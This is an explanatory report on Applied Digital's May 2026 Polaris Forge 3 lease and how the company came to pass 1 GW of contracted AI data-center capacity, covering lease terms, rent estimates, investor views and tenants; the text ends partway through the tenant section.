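# Applied Digital's Polaris Forge 3 lease and its passing of 1 GW of contracted capacity (May 2026)

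## What was announced in May 2026 and how the 1 GW is counted

Applied Digital is a company in Dallas, Texas, that builds data centers and leases them to firms running large-scale artificial intelligence (AI). On 20 May 2026, Applied Digital (2026) announced that a single tenant had leased all of its newest campus, Polaris Forge 3, for about 15 years. The campus is to supply 300 megawatts (MW) of electric power to the tenant's computers. Applied Digital did not name the tenant, but described it as a large American computing company with a strong credit rating, the same one that had leased another of its campuses, Delta Forge 1, a month before. It gave the location of Polaris Forge 3 only as "a northern state". The trade press had little more to go on than the name, which the campus shares with Polaris Forge 1 and 2, both in North Dakota according to Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks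 $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus*.

The lease raised Applied Digital's contracted capacity from 900 MW to 1,200 MW. In its headline, the company called passing one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) a "significant milestone". No tenant could use any of the added 300 MW yet. Applied Digital expected the first operations at Polaris Forge 3 in August 2027, fifteen months after the announcement.

### From hosting miners to building for AI

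Applied Digital says it was founded in 2021. It was originally called Applied Blockchain, and the cover of that company's *Form 10-K* (2022) has the same Dallas address that Applied Digital uses today. A Form 10-K is the annual report that a listed American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company first hosted cryptocurrency miners, who run computers around the clock to earn digital coins and mainly need cheap electricity. It supplied buildings and power for the miners' own machines.

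That business still has two hosting sites in North Dakota, one of 106 MW at Jamestown and one of 180 MW at Ellendale, according to Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026) for the year to 31 May 2026. Only one mining customer remains, with about a year and a half left on its contract, and the company expects the business to become less important.

The AI business keeps the same division of labor. Applied Digital finds land with access to power, then designs, builds and runs the data center. The tenant installs its own computers and pays rent. The company markets these buildings as "AI factories", meaning data centers with the heavy power supply and liquid cooling that AI chips need. The main changes are the customer and the length of the lease, which is about 15 years for AI tenants.

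Applied Digital's cloud business owns computers, which it keeps in rented space in other companies' data centers and makes available to customers. In May 2026 Applied Digital separated this business into a listed company, ChronoScale, and kept about 97% of it. The 1,200 MW comes entirely from leases on the AI campuses and excludes ChronoScale and the mining sites.

### What a leased megawatt is

Applied Digital most wants hyperscalers as tenants. These are companies that run cloud and AI computing at very large scale, though the term has no strict definition. When Applied Digital (2026) announced the Delta Forge 1 lease on 23 April, it called the new customer its third "hyperscale" tenant but only its second hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating. CoreWeave, a younger company that rents out AI computing, is the tenant it left out of the second count.

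An investment-grade credit rating is BBB- or better on the scale that S&P and Fitch use, or Baa3 or better on Moody's. It means the agency considers the borrower fairly unlikely to default. Applied Digital also describes tenants as "high investment-grade", its own looser term for a stronger rating, which does not correspond to any one grade. The rating matters to a landlord because the value of a 15-year lease depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying.

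Data center leases like these are sized in megawatts because power sets the limit on how many AI chips a building can run. There are two ways to count the megawatts:

- **Critical IT load** is the power available to the tenant's computers. Applied Digital calls this the "net" figure, and its leases are based on it.
- **Utility power** is the larger amount of grid power that supports the campus as a whole, including cooling, electrical losses and reserve. This is the "gross" figure.

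Polaris Forge 3 has 300 MW of capacity for the tenant's computers and about 430 MW of grid power, or about 1.43 MW of grid power for each megawatt of computing. The additional 130 MW or so covers cooling equipment, losses between the grid and the computers, and a reserve margin. The 430 MW is the supply Applied Digital has arranged to have available, not the amount the campus will draw at any given hour.

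Contracted capacity is critical IT load covered by signed leases, whether or not the building exists. Operating capacity is critical IT load that the landlord has delivered to a tenant and that is in service. Construction can start before or after a lease is signed. Applied Digital broke ground at Polaris Forge 2 on 18 August 2025, two months before it had a tenant there, and at Delta Forge 1 on 22 January 2026, three months before it had one. Neither site added to its contracted capacity until the lease was signed. Polaris Forge 3 counted in full on the day of the announcement.

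The leases are take-or-pay, so the tenant owes rent for delivered capacity whether or not it uses it. A tenant that needed only half of its 300 MW would still pay for all of it. But the obligation covers only capacity that Applied Digital has delivered, so a signed lease on an unfinished building does not yet bring in rent.

### The running total

Applied Digital signed its first AI leases with CoreWeave on 28 May 2025, for two buildings at Polaris Forge 1, next to the town of Ellendale. It added the rest of the contracted capacity within the following year. The first four dates below are signing dates, and the last three are the dates of Applied Digital's announcements.

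| Date | Campus | Tenant, as Applied Digital describes it | Critical IT load | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave | 250 MW | 250 MW |
| 28 August 2025 | Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave | 150 MW | 400 MW |
| 22 October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2 | US investment-grade hyperscaler | 200 MW | 600 MW |
| 23 April 2026 | Delta Forge 1 | A second US hyperscaler, "high investment-grade" | 300 MW | 900 MW |
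| 20 May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3 | Same tenant as at Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | 1,200 MW |
| 8 June 2026 | Delta Forge 2 | Same tenant again | 210 MW | 1,410 MW |
| 23 November 2026 | — | "Tier-one" investment-grade hyperscaler | 150 MW | 1,560 MW |

Applied Digital's contracted capacity reached 1,200 MW in May 2026, with 400 MW at Polaris Forge 1, 200 MW at Polaris Forge 2, and 300 MW each at Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3. Wes Cummins, the chairman and chief executive, said the company had signed all of it in eleven months. Counting from the first CoreWeave leases, it took closer to twelve, which is still very fast for a company with about 256 full-time employees. The pace was uneven, with one tenant leasing half of the capacity in the four weeks between 23 April and 20 May.

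On 8 June, Applied Digital (2026) announced a 210 MW lease at Delta Forge 2, in a southern state that it did not name. Its annual report includes this lease in the 1,410 MW total given for 31 May, eight days before the announcement, perhaps because the parties had already signed by then. The total for the May milestone excludes this lease and is 1,200 MW.

Applied Digital leased another 150 MW in November. The tenant signed for 18 years instead of the usual 15, and Stenlund (2026), in *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder*, reported that the company again declined to name it. Faisal (2026), in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW*, dated the announcement to 23 November and gave the first half of 2028 as the expected start of delivery, but named no campus. The running total of 1,560 MW is a sum of the separate leases, and the reported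 rent provides a rough check on it. The leases up to June carried about $36.2 billion of rent over their base terms, the years for which the tenants are bound. Adding $5.4 billion makes $41.6 billion, which fits Faisal's figure of more than $41 billion. It therefore seems unlikely that Applied Digital signed another large lease between June and November.

These totals exclude two other large figures that appear near them. The tenant at Polaris Forge 2 has a right of first refusal over a further 800 MW there, according to Parameter's *Applied Digital secures 5 billion hyperscaler lease for AI data center*. This right lets the tenant step in ahead of others if Applied Digital offers the space, but does not oblige it to lease anything, so the 800 MW is not contracted capacity. In the May announcement, Cummins also spoke of "more than 1.7 GW" that the company was marketing. This was utility power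 at new and existing sites that did not yet have tenants. It is easy to confuse with the gross total of the campuses already leased, which is about 1,670 MW.

### When the company passed 1 GW

The May lease raised Applied Digital's contracted critical IT load, the net count, from 900 MW to 1,200 MW, taking it past 1 GW as announced.

If Applied Digital counts a campus's full utility power once a tenant has leased it, its gross total passed 1 GW in April with the Delta Forge 1 lease. In May, the company put the utility power of its four leased campuses at about 1,670 MW. Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 1 each account for about 430 MW of that. The total was therefore about 1,240 MW without Polaris Forge 3, and about 810 MW for Polaris Forge 1 and 2 alone.

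| After the lease at | Net total (critical IT load) | Gross total (utility power) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 2, October 2025 | 600 MW | about 810 MW (by subtraction) |
| Delta Forge 1, April 2026 | 900 MW | about 1,240 MW (by subtraction) |
| Polaris Forge 3, May 2026 | 1,200 MW | about 1,670 MW |
| Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | 1,410 MW | about 2,150 MW |

To its credit, Applied Digital used the stricter of the two counts for its milestone, when it could have announced a gigawatt in April. But it has not used units consistently. In its April headline, it described Delta Forge 1 as "a 430 MW AI Factory Campus", although the lease covered 300 MW, while its headline for Delta Forge 2 gave the net figure of 210 MW. The two headlines make the first campus look about twice as large as the second. Measured the same way, it is less than one and a half times as large.

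The last row of the table gives another reason to prefer the net figure. The gross total rose by about 480 MW between May and June, but the new lease added only 210 MW of critical IT load. At Polaris Forge 3's ratio of grid power to IT load, a lease of that size would need about 300 MW from the grid. The other 180 MW may be room to expand at Delta Forge 2 or a revision to the figures for older campuses, but Applied Digital gave no breakdown in June. The gross total is a doubtful guide to how much tenants have leased because it can include power that no tenant has leased yet.

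Applied Digital's annual report also gives a net figure of about 1.5 GW of critical IT load "contracted and operating or under construction" at its five named campuses, about 90 MW more than the leases there add up to. The lease-by-lease total of 1,410 MW is safer to use for that date because readers can check it campus by campus.

All of these totals, net and gross, measure the capacity Applied Digital has agreed to supply under signed leases. Most of the data centers behind them were still unfinished when the company announced that it had passed 1 GW. By Applied Digital's own count, about 100 MW, or one twelfth of the 1,200 MW, was operating and earning revenue on 31 May 2026, all of it at Polaris Forge 1. The two old mining sites together had 286 MW of hosting capacity, still more than all the AI capacity then in service.

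## What the Polaris Forge 3 lease commits each side to

Under the lease, Applied Digital must build Polaris Forge 3, and the tenant must then pay about $7.5 billion in rent over about 15 years. Applied Digital described the terms in its May announcement and summarized them briefly in its annual report.

### The buildings, the term and the options

Applied Digital's annual report describes two leases covering two buildings. It does not give their sizes, but the company's standard building supplies about 150 MW, so the two are probably equal. The notes to the accounts mention only one lease, signed on 20 May, and the announcement uses both the singular and the plural.

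The number of leases could matter if one building is late. With separate leases, the tenant could start paying for the first building while it waited for the second, and problems at the second would not necessarily put the first building's lease at risk. A cross-default clause, which treats a breach of one lease as a breach of the other, would remove that protection. Applied Digital's summary does not mention such a clause, but the summary is only a few lines long.

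Applied Digital expects operations to begin in August 2027 and deliveries to finish in the second half of 2028. If each building's 15-year base term starts when that building is delivered, the terms will end in about 2042 and 2043.

The tenant can then renew up to three times, for five years each time. If it used every option, it would stay until about 2058, and Applied Digital estimates the rent for the whole period at about $18.2 billion. The renewals account for $10.7 billion of that, or nearly 60%, which the tenant has not yet committed to pay. The first risk Applied Digital lists in the announcement is that customers may not renew.

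The renewal options are valuable to the tenant even if it never uses them. Applied Digital could calculate the $18.2 billion only if the leases already set the renewal rent or a formula for it. The tenant can therefore renew at the agreed rent if market rents in 2042 are higher, or leave or use the threat of leaving to bargain if they are lower. Applied Digital has no right to make the tenant renew.

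### How the tenant could leave early

Applied Digital calls all its AI leases "non-cancellable". It says a tenant would owe "the full remaining contractual value" if it ended a lease "for convenience", which means choosing to leave when the landlord has done nothing wrong.

If the rent were a level $500 million a year and the tenant left Polaris Forge 3 after five years, it would owe $5 billion for the remaining ten. If it had to pay that at once and without a discount, leaving would cost more than keeping the buildings empty and paying the rent as it fell due. The tenant would do better to keep the lease and look for someone else to use the space, if the lease allows that. Applied Digital's summary does not cover subletting or whether the company would have to refund part of the payment if it found a new tenant.

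However, Applied Digital warns in the same annual report's risk factors that tenants may in some circumstances terminate their leases if construction is significantly late, and that it might then be unable to find another tenant quickly or on profitable terms. The warning covers its leases in general, so it does not prove that the Polaris Forge 3 tenant has this right. But a tenant this large would be unlikely to sign for an unfinished campus without some way to leave the lease if it were never finished.

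A right to terminate for delay is compatible with the "non-cancellable" label, which means that a tenant can't leave just because it changes its mind. But the right is worth most to a tenant that no longer wants the capacity. If demand for AI computing fell before 2028, a tenant that would have accepted a six-month delay in a strong market might use the same delay to leave without paying. Applied Digital would then have to find a replacement in a weak market. The take-or-pay terms therefore protect Applied Digital much better after delivery than before it.

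A tenant may have some room to bargain even after delivery. Applied Digital warns that if customers used less equipment or stopped using its buildings, it might in some cases have to lower its lease prices or risk losing those customers. Take-or-pay terms are meant to prevent that. The warning may be boilerplate, or Applied Digital may be acknowledging that, with three AI customers, it would hesitate to demand full payment from one of them.

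### Guaranties and remedies for delay

A landlord's parent company can guarantee that its subsidiary will deliver the building, and a tenant's parent can guarantee that its subsidiary will pay the rent. Applied Digital's leases with CoreWeave include both kinds of guaranty.

A separate Applied Digital subsidiary signed each of the three CoreWeave leases as landlord, and Applied Digital guaranteed what each subsidiary owed. In March 2026, CoreWeave moved its lease on a 150 MW building, and half of the data halls in a 100 MW building, to a wholly owned subsidiary. Applied Digital released CoreWeave from the 150 MW lease. In return, CoreWeave gave what the annual report calls "springing" guaranties, which normally take effect only if a specified event occurs. It also agreed to provide a $50 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant does not.

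A subsidiary of Applied Digital also signed the Polaris Forge 3 lease. The annual report's descriptions of that lease mention no guaranty on either side, though it may still have one. The tenant needs no parent guaranty if it is the rated company, but if it is a subsidiary, the parent's credit rating helps Applied Digital only to the extent that the parent has promised to pay.

Applied Digital describes each of its leases as a "direct" agreement with CoreWeave or an investment-grade hyperscaler. That description does not show which company in a group is bound to pay, because Applied Digital also uses it for the leases that CoreWeave's subsidiary now holds.

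The remedies for delay are just as unclear. Applied Digital says it could miss "ready for service dates" under its leases. Ready for service is the point at which it hands over a building or phase fit for the tenant's use, so the leases evidently contain deadlines. For Polaris Forge 3, its public summary does not give:

- the contractual deadline for either building, as opposed to the date Applied Digital expects to meet;
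- how late a building must be before the tenant can terminate;
- any rent reductions or damages that Applied Digital would owe for a shorter delay.

These terms significantly affect the value of the lease. A landlord that can deliver a year late at little cost has a much safer contract than one that loses its tenant after a 90-day delay, even though both could describe their leases as 15-year take-or-pay.

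It is also unclear what happens if a finished building loses power or cooling. In its cryptocurrency hosting business, Applied Digital deducts credits for poor service from its revenue. Its accounting policy for the AI leases does not mention such credits, though contracts for large data centers commonly include them.

### Who pays for electricity

Applied Digital deals directly with the utility. Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Secures Power Deal With MDU Resources*, reported in June that the company had signed an electric service agreement, the contract under which a utility supplies a large customer, for a 430 MW campus in North Dakota. The campus's size and region match those of Polaris Forge 3.

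The tenant should bear most of the cost in the end. Applied Digital says that under its leases, tenants generally reimburse most of its rental expenses, including power. It counts these reimbursements as revenue, on top of the rent.

The $7.5 billion probably excludes electricity. Applied Digital publishes a schedule of the minimum payments tenants owe under its AI leases, excluding reimbursed operating costs. Those payments total $35.8 billion, close to the $36.2 billion of contracted revenue it reports for the whole portfolio. The gap would be far wider if contracted revenue included power bills for more than a gigawatt of computing over 15 years.

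This term is valuable to the landlord. If the campus drew an average of 350 MW, a $10 increase in the price per megawatt-hour would add about $31 million to its yearly power bill. With full reimbursement, the tenant would pay that increase, and the rent Applied Digital receives would not change.

Applied Digital could still have to pay for electricity before the tenant moves in. Electricity contracts often have minimum charges, and the one for Applied Digital's old mining site at Jamestown had a minimum commitment of about $19 million. If the Polaris Forge 3 agreement has similar charges and they start before the lease does, the company may have no tenant to pass them on to. The tenant covers only "the majority" of expenses, and Applied Digital does not list the ones it keeps.

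The tenant pays separately for its computers, which cost much more than the power. Applied Digital sometimes buys and installs equipment for a tenant and charges its costs plus a markup. It earned $270.6 million from this work in the year to May 2026, more than twice what it earned from renting out AI data centers. Any such work at Polaris Forge 3 would probably be in addition to the $7.5 billion.

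### Estimating the yearly rent

Spread evenly over 15 years, $7.5 billion is $500 million a year. That is about $1.67 million a year for each of the 300 MW, or about $139 per kilowatt a month, which is how data center landlords usually quote prices.

The actual rent probably starts lower and rises. Applied Digital has not published the yearly increase, known as the escalator, but the two totals in its announcement allow an estimate. Assume that all 300 MW start together, that rent rises by the same percentage every year, and that it keeps rising at that rate through the 15 option years. Each option year then falls exactly 15 years after a matching year of the base term. If *g* is the yearly increase, the ratio of the two totals gives it directly:

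(1 + *g*)^15 = $10.7 billion ÷ $7.5 billion ≈ 1.43

This makes *g* about 2.4%. For base-term rent to total $7.5 billion, annual rent must start at about $421 million and reach about $587 million in the fifteenth year. The same method gives about 2.5% for Delta Forge 2, where Applied Digital reports $5.2 billion of base rent and $12.7 billion with all options. Rounding could explain the difference, and you would expect similar rates because the same tenant signed both leases within weeks of each other.

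The schedule of minimum payments casts some doubt on this estimate. The schedule, like the annual report's 1,410 MW total, almost certainly includes Delta Forge 2, although Applied Digital dates that lease to 5 June. Base rent for the other four campuses totals only $31 billion. Applied Digital expects to have delivered all five campuses by the end of 2028, so any later increase in the payments should come from escalators.

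The portfolio's scheduled payments rise by $19 million, or 0.8%, from $2,281 million in the year ending May 2030 to $2,300 million in the year ending May 2031. If Delta Forge 1 has the same terms as Polaris Forge 3, and the tenant's three leases all rise by about 2.4% a year, those three alone should add about $28 million, which is more than the increase for the whole portfolio.

Rent at Polaris Forge 3 seems likely to rise by less than 2.4% a year during the base term and then jump when the tenant renews. Rent on the other campuses could instead be falling, but that would be unusual. The schedule also excludes variable increases, such as any tied to inflation, so it may leave out some of the growth.

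At the other extreme, rent could stay at $500 million a year for the whole base term. Rent in the option periods would then have to average $713 million a year, 43% more, a large jump for a renewal. First-year rent on the full campus is probably between $421 million and $500 million. Applied Digital's reported revenue will not show the first-year figure, because accounting rules require the company to spread the minimum rent evenly over the lease, whatever the tenant pays in a given year.

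### What the rent is worth in today's money

A dollar of rent in 2042 is worth much less than a dollar now. Present value allows for this by reducing each future payment at a chosen yearly interest rate, the discount rate. The estimates below value the base-term rent at the start of the lease. They assume that Applied Digital delivers the full 300 MW at once and that the tenant makes every payment, one at the end of each year.

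| Rent during the base term | First-year rent | Value at 5% | Value at 7% | Value at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 2.4% a year | $421 million | $5.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Stays level | $500 million | $5.2 billion | $4.6 billion | $4.0 billion |

The middle discount rate of 7% is the interest rate on the bonds that Applied Digital sold in June 2026. At that rate, the $7.5 billion has a present value of about $4.4 billion, or slightly more if rent rises slowly. The present value depends much more on the discount rate than on the escalator, which is uncertain. Monthly payments would add about 3%.

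The lease had not started when it was announced in May 2026, so it was worth less than $4.4 billion then. Discounting for the 15 months until August 2027 lowers its value to about $4.1 billion, and the later delivery of the second building would reduce it further.

The larger headline figure, $18.2 billion, shrinks even more. If the tenant were certain to use every option, it would be worth about $6.7 billion at the start of the lease, including about $2.3 billion for the $10.7 billion of option rent. Even $6.7 billion is a generous estimate, because the tenant will renew only if doing so suits it at the time.

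All these figures are for rent. Applied Digital still has to use that rent to pay for the buildings and the interest on its construction debt.

### The price against Applied Digital's other leases

To compare leases of different sizes, the table gives each campus's average annual rent per megawatt, which is its base rent divided by its capacity and the years in its base term. The Polaris Forge 2 terms also appear in Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*, and the figures for the November 2026 lease come from Faisal.

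| Lease | Base rent | Capacity | Base term | Average rent per MW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1 | $11.0 billion | 400 MW | 15 years | $1.83 million |
| Polaris Forge 2 | $5.0 billion | 200 MW | 15 years | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 1 | $7.5 billion | 300 MW | 15 years | $1.67 million |
| Polaris Forge 3 | $7.5 billion | 300 MW | 15 years | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 2 | $5.2 billion | 210 MW | 15 years | $1.65 million |
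| November 2026 lease | $5.4 billion | 150 MW | 18 years | $2.00 million |

The rent at Polaris Forge 3 was typical for Applied Digital when it signed the lease. Two hyperscalers agreed to almost the same average rent at four campuses between October 2025 and June 2026. CoreWeave pays about 10% more at Polaris Forge 1, which is consistent with its weaker credit, although the buildings and terms may also differ.

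According to Faisal, the tenant in the November lease can extend its 18-year term to 33 years, which would bring the total rent to about $12.7 billion. Delivery depends on Applied Digital reaching development milestones, making utility arrangements and getting regulatory approvals.

The November lease's average rent of $2.0 million per megawatt a year is 20% higher than at Polaris Forge 3. Part of the gap comes from the longer term, because the average includes three more years at the end, when rent is likely to be highest. Rent also seems to rise faster under the November lease. Assuming constant growth, as before, it starts at about $1.54 million per megawatt and rises about 3% a year, compared with a starting rent of $1.40 million at Polaris Forge 3. On these estimates, the November tenant will pay about 9% more per megawatt in the first year and about 14% more over the first 15 years.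 If both rents were level, the gap would be 20% throughout.

At a price 14% higher, Polaris Forge 3 would bring in about $1.1 billion more over its base term. Applied Digital may therefore have signed too early to benefit from a rise in rents, though one lease is weak evidence for that. The November tenant may be paying for a more expensive building, or Applied Digital may have charged more for a longer commitment. Signing in May also secured a tenant for all 300 MW, which Applied Digital could not have counted on six months later.

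A low rent also makes the lease safer in one respect, because a tenant that pays less than it would for new space has less reason to leave over a construction delay or to press for a lower price. If market rents fell below the May price before the buildings were ready, the delay terms, which Applied Digital has not disclosed, would matter much more to the company.

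## Two readings of the milestone: secured income or a promise to build

The company and the analysts who favor its shares treat Applied Digital's 1,200 MW as income that creditworthy tenants have already agreed to pay. More cautious investors and commentators see it as buildings that the company must finance, power and finish before tenants owe rent. Both groups rely on the same leases and often the same annual report.

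### The case for secured income

Supporters point first to the tenants' ability to pay. In May, Applied Digital attributed about 65% of its $31 billion of contracted revenue to investment-grade hyperscalers. Such a company should be able to pay $500 million a year for a campus out of its much larger business, and the take-or-pay terms require it to do so.

John Todaro, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told clients on 21 May that the Polaris Forge 3 lease makes Applied Digital's future revenue unusually predictable and "de-risks" the company's construction spending (Khan, 2026, *Needham says Polaris Forge 3 lease agreement could drive Applied Digital stock higher*). A developer that builds without a tenant may end up with an empty building and a loan to repay. Applied Digital has a tenant for every megawatt at Polaris Forge 3 and can show the lease to lenders.

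Wes Cummins, the chief executive, put more weight on who the tenant was. In the May announcement he presented the second 300 MW lease with the same hyperscaler as a sign of confidence in a "disciplined, repeatable" way of building. By Applied Digital's (2026) July call on its annual results, that customer had leased three campuses in three states for about $20 billion in base rent. The customer had not yet received a building from Applied Digital, so it was judging the design and the company's work for other customers.

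Cummins calls the method a franchise model. Each new campus gets the same core of 15 to 20 managers, who report directly to headquarters. The buildings share a standard design, which lets Applied Digital order electrical, cooling and backup equipment in bulk from the same suppliers. According to the annual report, building about 150 MW takes 14 to 18 months. Cummins also said that every major hyperscaler had approved Applied Digital as a supplier, a status the company describes as hard to obtain.

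Todaro said the May lease took under 30 days and treated that speed as further evidence that the company executes well. It is better evidence that Applied Digital can sign leases quickly than that it can build quickly. Compass Point, another research firm that favors the shares, repeated its "Buy" rating after Applied Digital delivered 75 MW at Polaris Forge 1 on schedule, according to AllMind's *Compass Point reiterates Applied Digital stock rating on data center milestone*.

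Supporters also think tenants have few other places to go. In July, Cummins called power the industry's most valuable and constrained resource. The annual report cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American data centers could be more than 45 GW short of power by 2030. If that is roughly right, a company that already controls large sites with grid connections can choose its tenants and raise its prices. Cummins also said in July that rents had risen over the previous six months, and the 150 MW lease in November did carry a higher rent per megawatt. Scott reported that Roth Capital, a brokerage, thought that lease supported its long-held view of where Applied Digital's rents were heading.

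Cummins described the profit to CNBC on 18 November, saying that customers pay "yields in the low double digits" while the company borrows at around 7%, and that "we take the spread in between in locked in contracts". He seems to use "yield" to mean the yearly rent, after running costs, as a share of the building's cost. Suppose a building costs $100 million, the yield is 11% and Applied Digital borrows the full amount at 7%. It would collect $11 million a year, pay $7 million in interest and have $4 million left to repay the loan and reward its shareholders.

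Alex Sirois, who owns the shares and buys more when they fall, accepts that construction is painful and expects the reward afterwards. In *I'm Treating Applied Digital Like a Long-Term Call Option on $41B+* (2026), he compares the shares to a call option, a contract that costs little and pays off only if things go well. He would rather own the landlord, which collects the rent, than CoreWeave, which has to find the money to pay it. His argument is more careful than calling the rent guaranteed, since people do not usually call an asset an option if they think the payoff is certain.

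### The case for a promise to build

A signed lease gives Applied Digital a tenant, but the company could still fail to finish the building. In *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*, Prior (2026) treats the contracted total as potential income until most of the capacity is running. He notes that about three quarters of the minimum payments fall due after May 2031.

That share is less worrying than it sounds, because a 15-year lease that starts in 2028 has most of its rent after 2031 even if the landlord delivers on time. A better reason for concern is that Applied Digital has to spend billions of dollars first, while the rent that justifies the spending arrives over the following 15 years.

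The leases protect Applied Digital least during construction, when a long delay may let tenants terminate. Even if a tenant pays to leave, shareholders may not benefit much. According to Prior, the company's 7% bonds due in 2031 require it to use certain termination fees to pay off that debt unless it finds a replacement tenant. Bondholders would therefore have first claim on some of the money that makes the leases look safe.

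Applied Digital supplies much of the cautious case in its annual report. It expects to need "substantial additional capital" and warns that it may not get enough, or not on acceptable terms. New shares would dilute existing owners, and new lenders would probably rank ahead of them for payment. The company will also probably have to refinance some of its existing debt, possibly at higher rates. Listed companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. But the refinancing warning does show a gap in Cummins's account of the spread. The tenants' rent is fixed for 15 years, but the company's main bonds come due in 2030 and 2031, so its borrowing costs are not fixed for the whole period.

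The small number of tenants adds to the worry. One of Applied Digital's three AI customers provided 59% of its revenue from continuing operations in the year to May 2026. The company warns that financial trouble at one customer could materially damage its results, and it expects to keep depending on a few customers because there are few hyperscalers.

Even the strongest of these customers are spending heavily. Jeffrey Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, cited Bloomberg's estimates in November when he wrote that the six largest American hyperscalers would probably have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning they would invest more cash than their businesses produce. He also expected political opposition to slow data center construction, though probably not until 2028, and warned that rising financing costs could make some projects unworkable. Buchbinder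 was writing about the whole sector, but Prior applied the warning to Applied Digital, which plans to finish several campuses around 2028.

#### How credit analysts treat similar companies

Credit rating agencies assess the risk of lending against data centers that are leased but unfinished, and their judgments on comparable projects give the cautious view some support. Fitch rated $1.4 billion of bonds from Cipher Mining, a competitor that also began in cryptocurrency, at BB-, three steps below investment grade. Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025) attributes the rating to "elevated completion risk", mainly because of an aggressive schedule. The bonds fell short of investment grade even though Amazon's cloud business was one of the project's main tenants.

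In *Case Study: Data Centers*, Moody's examined similar concerns at WULF Compute, part of TeraWulf, another former miner. It counted the long leases, some with support from Google, as stabilizing, and weighed them against construction risk, the small number of tenants and the company's experience in the sector. It also considered protections for lenders, such as a reserve account for debt payments and limits on further borrowing.

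A third case shows that bonds for an unfinished campus can earn a higher rating. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, gave a preliminary investment-grade rating of BBB to $14 billion of bonds for a leased project in Michigan. It cited a parent company's guaranty of completion, a fixed date for rent to start and limits on the tenant's right to terminate. Lenders can evidently treat rent from an unbuilt data center as fairly secure if the contracts put enough of the construction risk on someone else. Applied Digital has not published comparable terms for Polaris Forge 3.

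Weiss Ratings took a harsher view of Applied Digital's shares, grading them D, or "Sell", in *Applied Digital Corporation (APLD) Down 9.1%* (2026). The grade did not assess the company's ability to repay debt. Weiss cited large losses and how quickly the company was using up cash. Both are normal for a company that has to build before it collects rent, so the grade is better evidence of how uncomfortable it is to own the shares now than of whether the leases will pay.

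### What neither side disputes

None of the people cited here doubts that the leases bind the tenants, and all agree that most of the capacity is unfinished and that the company needs more outside money to build it. Prior uses the company's own schedule of minimum payments, and Sirois names debt and dilution as the main threats to an investment he keeps adding to.

The renewal options are not really in dispute either. Khan calls them "expansion options", which suggests more megawatts, but they only add years to the lease. If the Polaris Forge 3 tenant left in 2042 after paying for the full base term, supporters would still have been right about the $7.5 billion.

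### Where they part

The disagreement is about whether the tenants will keep paying, power and permits will arrive, the buildings will open on time, and the rent will exceed the cost of capital. A campus needs all four to provide the income that supporters describe. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, all four would happen about two times in three. They are not independent, since strong demand for AI would make tenants more willing to pay and lenders more willing to lend, but the calculation helps explain how people who accept the same facts can reach such different conclusions.

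The most informative evidence about the tenants would be whether they keep paying rent under financial pressure. CoreWeave is the first test because it already pays rent and its finances are strained. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's rating rose from BB to A3, an investment-grade level, with a debt refinancing in March. But Scott reported in November that its bonds due in 2031 yielded close to 18%, which suggests that investors see a serious risk of default. The A3 rating therefore probably applies to a subsidiary's debt and not to CoreWeave as a whole. If CoreWeave and the hyperscalers pay in full through a slump in AI spending, that would be strong evidence for secured income. A missed payment, a renegotiated rent or a departure over a delay would support the cautious view, especially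 if Applied Digital could replace the tenant only at a lower rent.

Power and permits matter before any rent is due. Applied Digital says each megawatt it classes as secured and under construction is backed by land it controls "and/or" a utility agreement, wording that would let a megawatt qualify with land alone. For Polaris Forge 3, the secured-income reading depends on the full 430 MW of grid power being available as the two buildings open, with local approvals intact. A late grid connection, a refused permit or a successful legal challenge would show that Applied Digital signed the lease before it had everything needed to fulfill it.

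The construction dispute will be the easiest to settle, because the company has published dates. Applied Digital delivered its first buildings on schedule, but it now has to work on several campuses at once. Sirois reports that in October management expected to bring more than 600 MW into service over the following 12 months, compared with 250 MW over the previous 12. Meeting that target would be good evidence that the design can be repeated at scale, and opening Polaris Forge 3 in August 2027 would be better evidence for this lease. A delay of a few weeks would prove little, but delays of several months at more than one campus would favor the cautious view even if no tenant left, because interest would build up while rent was delayed.

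The next test of the company's cost of capital should come in early 2027, when its chief financial officer, Saidal Mohmand, expects to arrange more project debt. Scott argues that a rate near 7% would support the optimistic case, while one near the 9.25% on the company's November 2025 bonds would send much more of the rent to lenders. In the $100 million example, the higher rate would cut what is left after interest from $4 million a year to $1.75 million. Shareholders also bear the cost of dilution. By Sirois's figures, the number of Applied Digital shares has risen from 201 million to 292 million, so an investor who held the same number throughout now owns a stake about 31% smaller. The company could therefore earn its spread on every building and still disappoint its shareholders if it had to sell too many new shares to finish the buildings.

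## The tenants behind the gigawatt and the one that keeps signing

By May 2026, Applied Digital had leased out 1,200 MW, half of it to a customer it will not name. CoreWeave had leased a third, all at Polaris Forge 1, and a company that the local electric cooperative identifies as Oracle had leased the remaining sixth, at Polaris Forge 2. The case that this income is secure depends most on the unnamed customer, which owes the most rent and, according to Applied Digital, has the strongest credit.

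### Three leases in six weeks

The unnamed customer first signed on 23 April, taking two leases for 300 MW at Delta Forge 1 in Boyce, Louisiana, worth about $7.5 billion in base rent. Four weeks later, it leased the same capacity at Polaris Forge 3 for the same base rent. Applied Digital plans to spend $3.6 billion on the Boyce campus, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*.

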